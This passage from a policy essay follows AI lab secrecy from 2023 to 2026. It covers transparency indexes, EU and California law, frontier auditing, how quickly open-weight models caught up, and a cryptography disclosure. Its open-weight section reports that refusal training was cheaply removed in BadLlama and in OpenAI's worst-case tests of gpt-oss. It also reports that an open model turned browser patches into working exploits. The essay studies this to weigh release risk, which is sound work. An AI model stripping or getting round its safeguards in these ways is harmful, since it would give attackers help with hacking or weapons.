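*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average then fell to about 41. OpenAI lost 14 points, and among the six companies scored every year, it fell from second in 2023 to second-to-last. Much of this may come from changes in the scoring, since the researchers had replaced many of the questions and made others stricter. But some comparisons don't depend on those changes. For example, OpenAI got a point in 2024 because the owner of GPT-4's hardware was public, but didn't get one in 2025 for o3, released that April, because it did not say who provided the computing.

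Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave o3 one of the 34 points available for information about how a developer built its model. OpenAI earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that OpenAI got no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes size and architecture. OpenAI also didn't get the point for measuring how far o3's training data overlapped with its tests. It had published such a check for GPT-4, though a flawed one, so it had become less open on this question.

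Outside testing has improved since GPT-4. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center had no access to the final version of that model. For o3, OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions and the final launch candidates, and the US and British governments' AI safety institutes tested for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI now publishes a good deal about how its models behave in tests, but very little about how it makes them.

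### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document each model's architecture, number of parameters, training method, data, compute and energy use, and to give this to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training data. The official template for that summary covers the main public datasets and the web domains from which the developer collected the most text, but not individual works. This would partly answer Schmidt, but it would not let anyone check whether a particular exam question was in the data.

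The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the Commission and meet further safety requirements. GPT-4 would be above that threshold if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Developers therefore have to calculate a figure that OpenAI treated as a trade secret in 2023, and report it to the regulator if it exceeds the threshold.

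California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about safety practices and does not require anyone to publish a model's size, architecture or training compute. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets. Companies report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

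If both laws had applied in March 2023, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of GPT-4's training data but could have kept nearly everything else on its list from the public.

### From advisers to auditors

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI described itself as "committed to independent auditing" and promised to consult outside advisers about disclosure. It does not appear to have announced who these advisers were or what they recommended. The outside testers of o3 looked for dangerous abilities, and nobody asked them whether OpenAI should publish more.

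The most detailed recent proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. He and his co-authors accept part of OpenAI's case for secrecy. They think many details about safety and security are rightly confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. They propose showing the details to independent auditors, who would check a company's claims about safety and security and publish their conclusions. Depending on the audit, the auditors might interview staff and examine a model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions.

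The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and look at risks across the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the proposal, the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

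OpenAI's promise in 2023 was much weaker. Its advisers would have seen only what OpenAI chose to show them, and OpenAI could have ignored their opinion without anyone knowing. An auditor's published conclusion gives customers and governments something to act on.

Current practice is still far from this. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Participation was voluntary, contracts were usually confidential, and evaluators depended on the companies for access and sometimes for money. The researchers cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. That danger is probably greater in AI, where only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The researchers propose a body to supervise auditors,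 which could revoke their accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

Even a good audit of this kind would leave some of the 2023 complaints unresolved. It would cover safety and security, so it probably wouldn't cover a claim like the bar exam percentile. Auditors could find that a company's statements about its safeguards were false, but the company would still decide how much to tell everyone else, unless a law specified what it had to disclose. Whittlestone had wanted someone other than the companies to make that decision.

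## How the two reasons for secrecy have held up, 2023 to 2026

If OpenAI kept GPT-4's technical details secret mainly to stay ahead of its competitors, it stayed ahead for about a year. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and reported a score of 90.0 percent on the MMLU test, above GPT-4's 86.4. But Google had sampled 32 worked answers to each question. With OpenAI's simpler procedure, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, released Claude 3 Opus on March 4, 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8 percent by the simpler procedure, and later that month it overtook the newest version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models.

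Developers of open-weight models needed longer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 87.3 percent when it came out in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. But on SemiAnalysis's combined score from four tests, it was the first open-weight model to catch up with even GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. No open-weight model matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's improved model of May 2024, until the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 that December. Open-weight developers therefore probably caught up with the original GPT-4 between 16 and 21 months after its launch.

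It is hard to say how much of that lead OpenAI owed to secrecy. GPT-3 offers a rough comparison, because OpenAI published most of its technical details in May 2020. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released a model of similar size and ability about 15 months later, and Meta offered researchers the weights of another after almost two years. So rivals took at least as long to match GPT-3 as they did to match GPT-4. But after ChatGPT's success, far more money went into matching GPT-4, and rivals might have done it sooner if they had known its details.

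Competitors also had some information about OpenAI's work. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, had helped found Anthropic, and from July 2023 anyone could read GPT-4's leaked specifications. Secrecy may have gained OpenAI some months, but there is little sign that it gained more.

### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek released its weights and also explained in detail how it had made its models. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of parameters (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token), the amount of text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the processor time (2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800s). The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

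6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Methods had improved so much in 21 months that OpenAI's 2022 recipe would have been of limited use to DeepSeek by then. DeepSeek was much less open about its data, and did not list the sources of its text.

A second case shows more clearly what a method is worth. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. It hid most of this reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek matched o1 on several tests in January 2025 with a model called R1, and published the method. It gave a model problems whose answers a program could check, had it try each problem several times, and scored each attempt against the others:

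A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. In DeepSeek's main experiment, this training raised a model's accuracy on the AIME, an American high school mathematics contest, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

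Within days, a group at Berkeley used the method to reproduce the effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30. Moonshot, another Chinese company, later built its Kimi K2 model on an architecture very similar to V3's. So OpenAI was right that technical details help competitors, but hiding its reasoning method protected it for only four months. OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, a company that sells access to a model gives its rivals useful material no matter how little it publishes.

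### OpenAI releases weights again

On January 31, 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the highest priority. He also expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in earlier years.

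In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It disclosed the larger model's parameter count (117 billion), number of layers (36) and processor time (2.1 million hours), all of which it had withheld for GPT-4. Hiding the first two would have been pointless, since anyone can count them in the weights. OpenAI still said very little about the training data, and two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing the weights.

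OpenAI did take the safety question seriously this time. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking contests with a computer terminal. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. In biology, the retrained model was slightly better than existing open-weight models.

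This is a far better safety argument than OpenAI offered for GPT-4, because it concerns a particular model and particular harms, and a test could have disproved it. Its weakness is that the researchers could only use 2025 training methods, and people can apply later methods to the same weights.

### Is open-sourcing unwise?

Sutskever predicted in March 2023 that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. As a forecast of opinion, this has failed. His former company releases weights again, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models, and several Chinese companies publish strong ones, as does Amazon with Ergo. A few people have moved some way toward his view. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called open source "the path forward" in July 2024, but a year later wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it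 open-sourced.

Sutskever could still be right that open-sourcing AI is unwise, even if many people disagree. Soon after GPT-4's launch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why foreign governments weren't using GPT for propaganda. Sutskever said he could imagine them trying it with open-source models. Propaganda is a fairly mild danger, and his supporters now have better examples.

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it or repair its safeguards, and the training that makes it refuse requests is cheap to undo. In 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed this training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Even unmodified, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI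 caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a more worrying result for the next version, GLM-5.3, which turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 apiece. Software makers often publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, so such attacks can reach users who are not yet protected.

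If closed models usually get a dangerous ability first, defenders have until the open-weight models catch up to prepare for it. Estimates of that interval vary:

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best models on sale | About 3 months |

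The second row comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so defenders have been losing time. The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. It ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models.

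These figures depend a good deal on the tests. An earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, found that it was widest only a month earlier. All of these estimates leave out the stronger models that companies have not released, so the true gap between what exists and what anyone can download is larger, though the public can't measure it.

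The case for release starts from marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and set out six steps for estimating it: identifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defenses, showing what open models add, assessing how easily people could defend against the addition, and stating the assumptions. When they applied these steps to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, bioweapons and disinformation, they found that most of the studies had skipped some. Several had shown that a model could supply dangerous information but had not checked whether a search engine could too. The evidence of added harm was strong for sexual images of real people and of children,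 which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

Kapoor and colleagues also listed benefits of open weights, which let more people decide how a model should behave, allow research that a company's interface doesn't permit, and reduce the power concentrated in a few companies. Open weights also solve a problem that GPT-4's users had, because a researcher who has downloaded a model can repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later.

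Their argument has held up well for models of GPT-4's level. People have been able to download such models since 2024, and the great harms Sutskever warned of have not followed. The argument is weaker for hacking in 2026. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, while others bought illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Advocates of openness can fairly say that keeping weights private did not stop the resellers. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and price matters greatly when one program can attack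 thousands of organizations. The Decoder reported that AISI had also found open models much cheaper to run than the closed ones they matched.

Judging each release by its marginal risk has a further problem, because the baseline rises with every release. If each new open-weight model adds 5 percent to what an attacker can do, each looks harmless compared with the last, yet after fifteen releases the attacker can do twice as much. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models has this weakness, but its comparison with a fixed danger threshold does not.

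Moonshot tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that attackers would have less to unlock. This is more promising than teaching a model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that models trained without text on biological threats still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore it, though they could use such information if someone supplied it. Moonshot's removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Finding flaws in software is close to ordinary programming, so a developer probably can't remove much of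 the skill without making the model worse at programming, its main job.

Sutskever's warning is therefore stronger now than when he gave it, at least for releasing the weights of the most capable models. It does less to justify one company's secrecy, because OpenAI can't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing their own weights a few months later. Keeping its weights private gives everyone else only those few months.

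### Withholding a method instead of everything

OpenAI's secrecy in December 2026 fits this reasoning much better. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did disclose that the weaknesses were mathematical, posed no immediate threat, and did not affect the government's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies advised everyone to switch to those standards and planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

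Anthropic had been more open when the risk was lower. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

OpenAI withheld nearly everything about GPT-4, citing a danger that it expected mostly in the future. The cryptographic methods are dangerous now because people still rely on the old algorithms, and the danger will shrink as people replace those algorithms. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that an outside body, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed the discovery as new and valid. Commercial advantage is also a less likely motive than it was with GPT-4, because the two companies are close rivals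 and each already has its own results. It could still explain why they kept the dates secret, since the dates might show how fast their unreleased models are improving, but so could a wish not to inform hostile governments.

Secrecy of this kind also works only for a limited time. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months, and they noted in the statement that American laboratories are not the only ones.

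### Sutskever after OpenAI

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month. SSI has been far more secretive than OpenAI. In August 2026, *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, noted that SSI had published no research in two years and that its website had long held little more than a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that SSI had no product or revenue when it announced Nvidia's investment in July. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" but did not describe it. A month later, one of its investors said a first model was only days away, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), while Sutskever kept silent.

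Sutskever had explained some of his thinking in a second interview with Patel in November 2025. When Patel asked how models might learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Competition was therefore still a reason for secrecy, even at a company with no product to sell.

However, he had changed his mind about showing people AI. SSI's original plan was to build a superintelligent system without releasing anything weaker first, to avoid the market's "rat race". Sutskever still saw merit in that, but over the past year he had given more weight to AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He said that people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine systems much more powerful than the ones they use. An essay about such a system would not convince them, so "you've got to be showing the thing".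 He expected that once AI felt powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors would work together on it, and governments and the public would want to act. He hedged about whether this would alter SSI's plans.

None of this contradicts what Sutskever told Vincent in 2023, because a company can let people use a model without releasing its weights or explaining how it works. But competitors can still learn something from a public model. Patel suggested that the first company to build a system that learns like a person would show the others how to do it by releasing it. Sutskever thought they would learn only that something different was possible, and would then try to work out how. Lambert had made the same point about GPT-4 in 2023.
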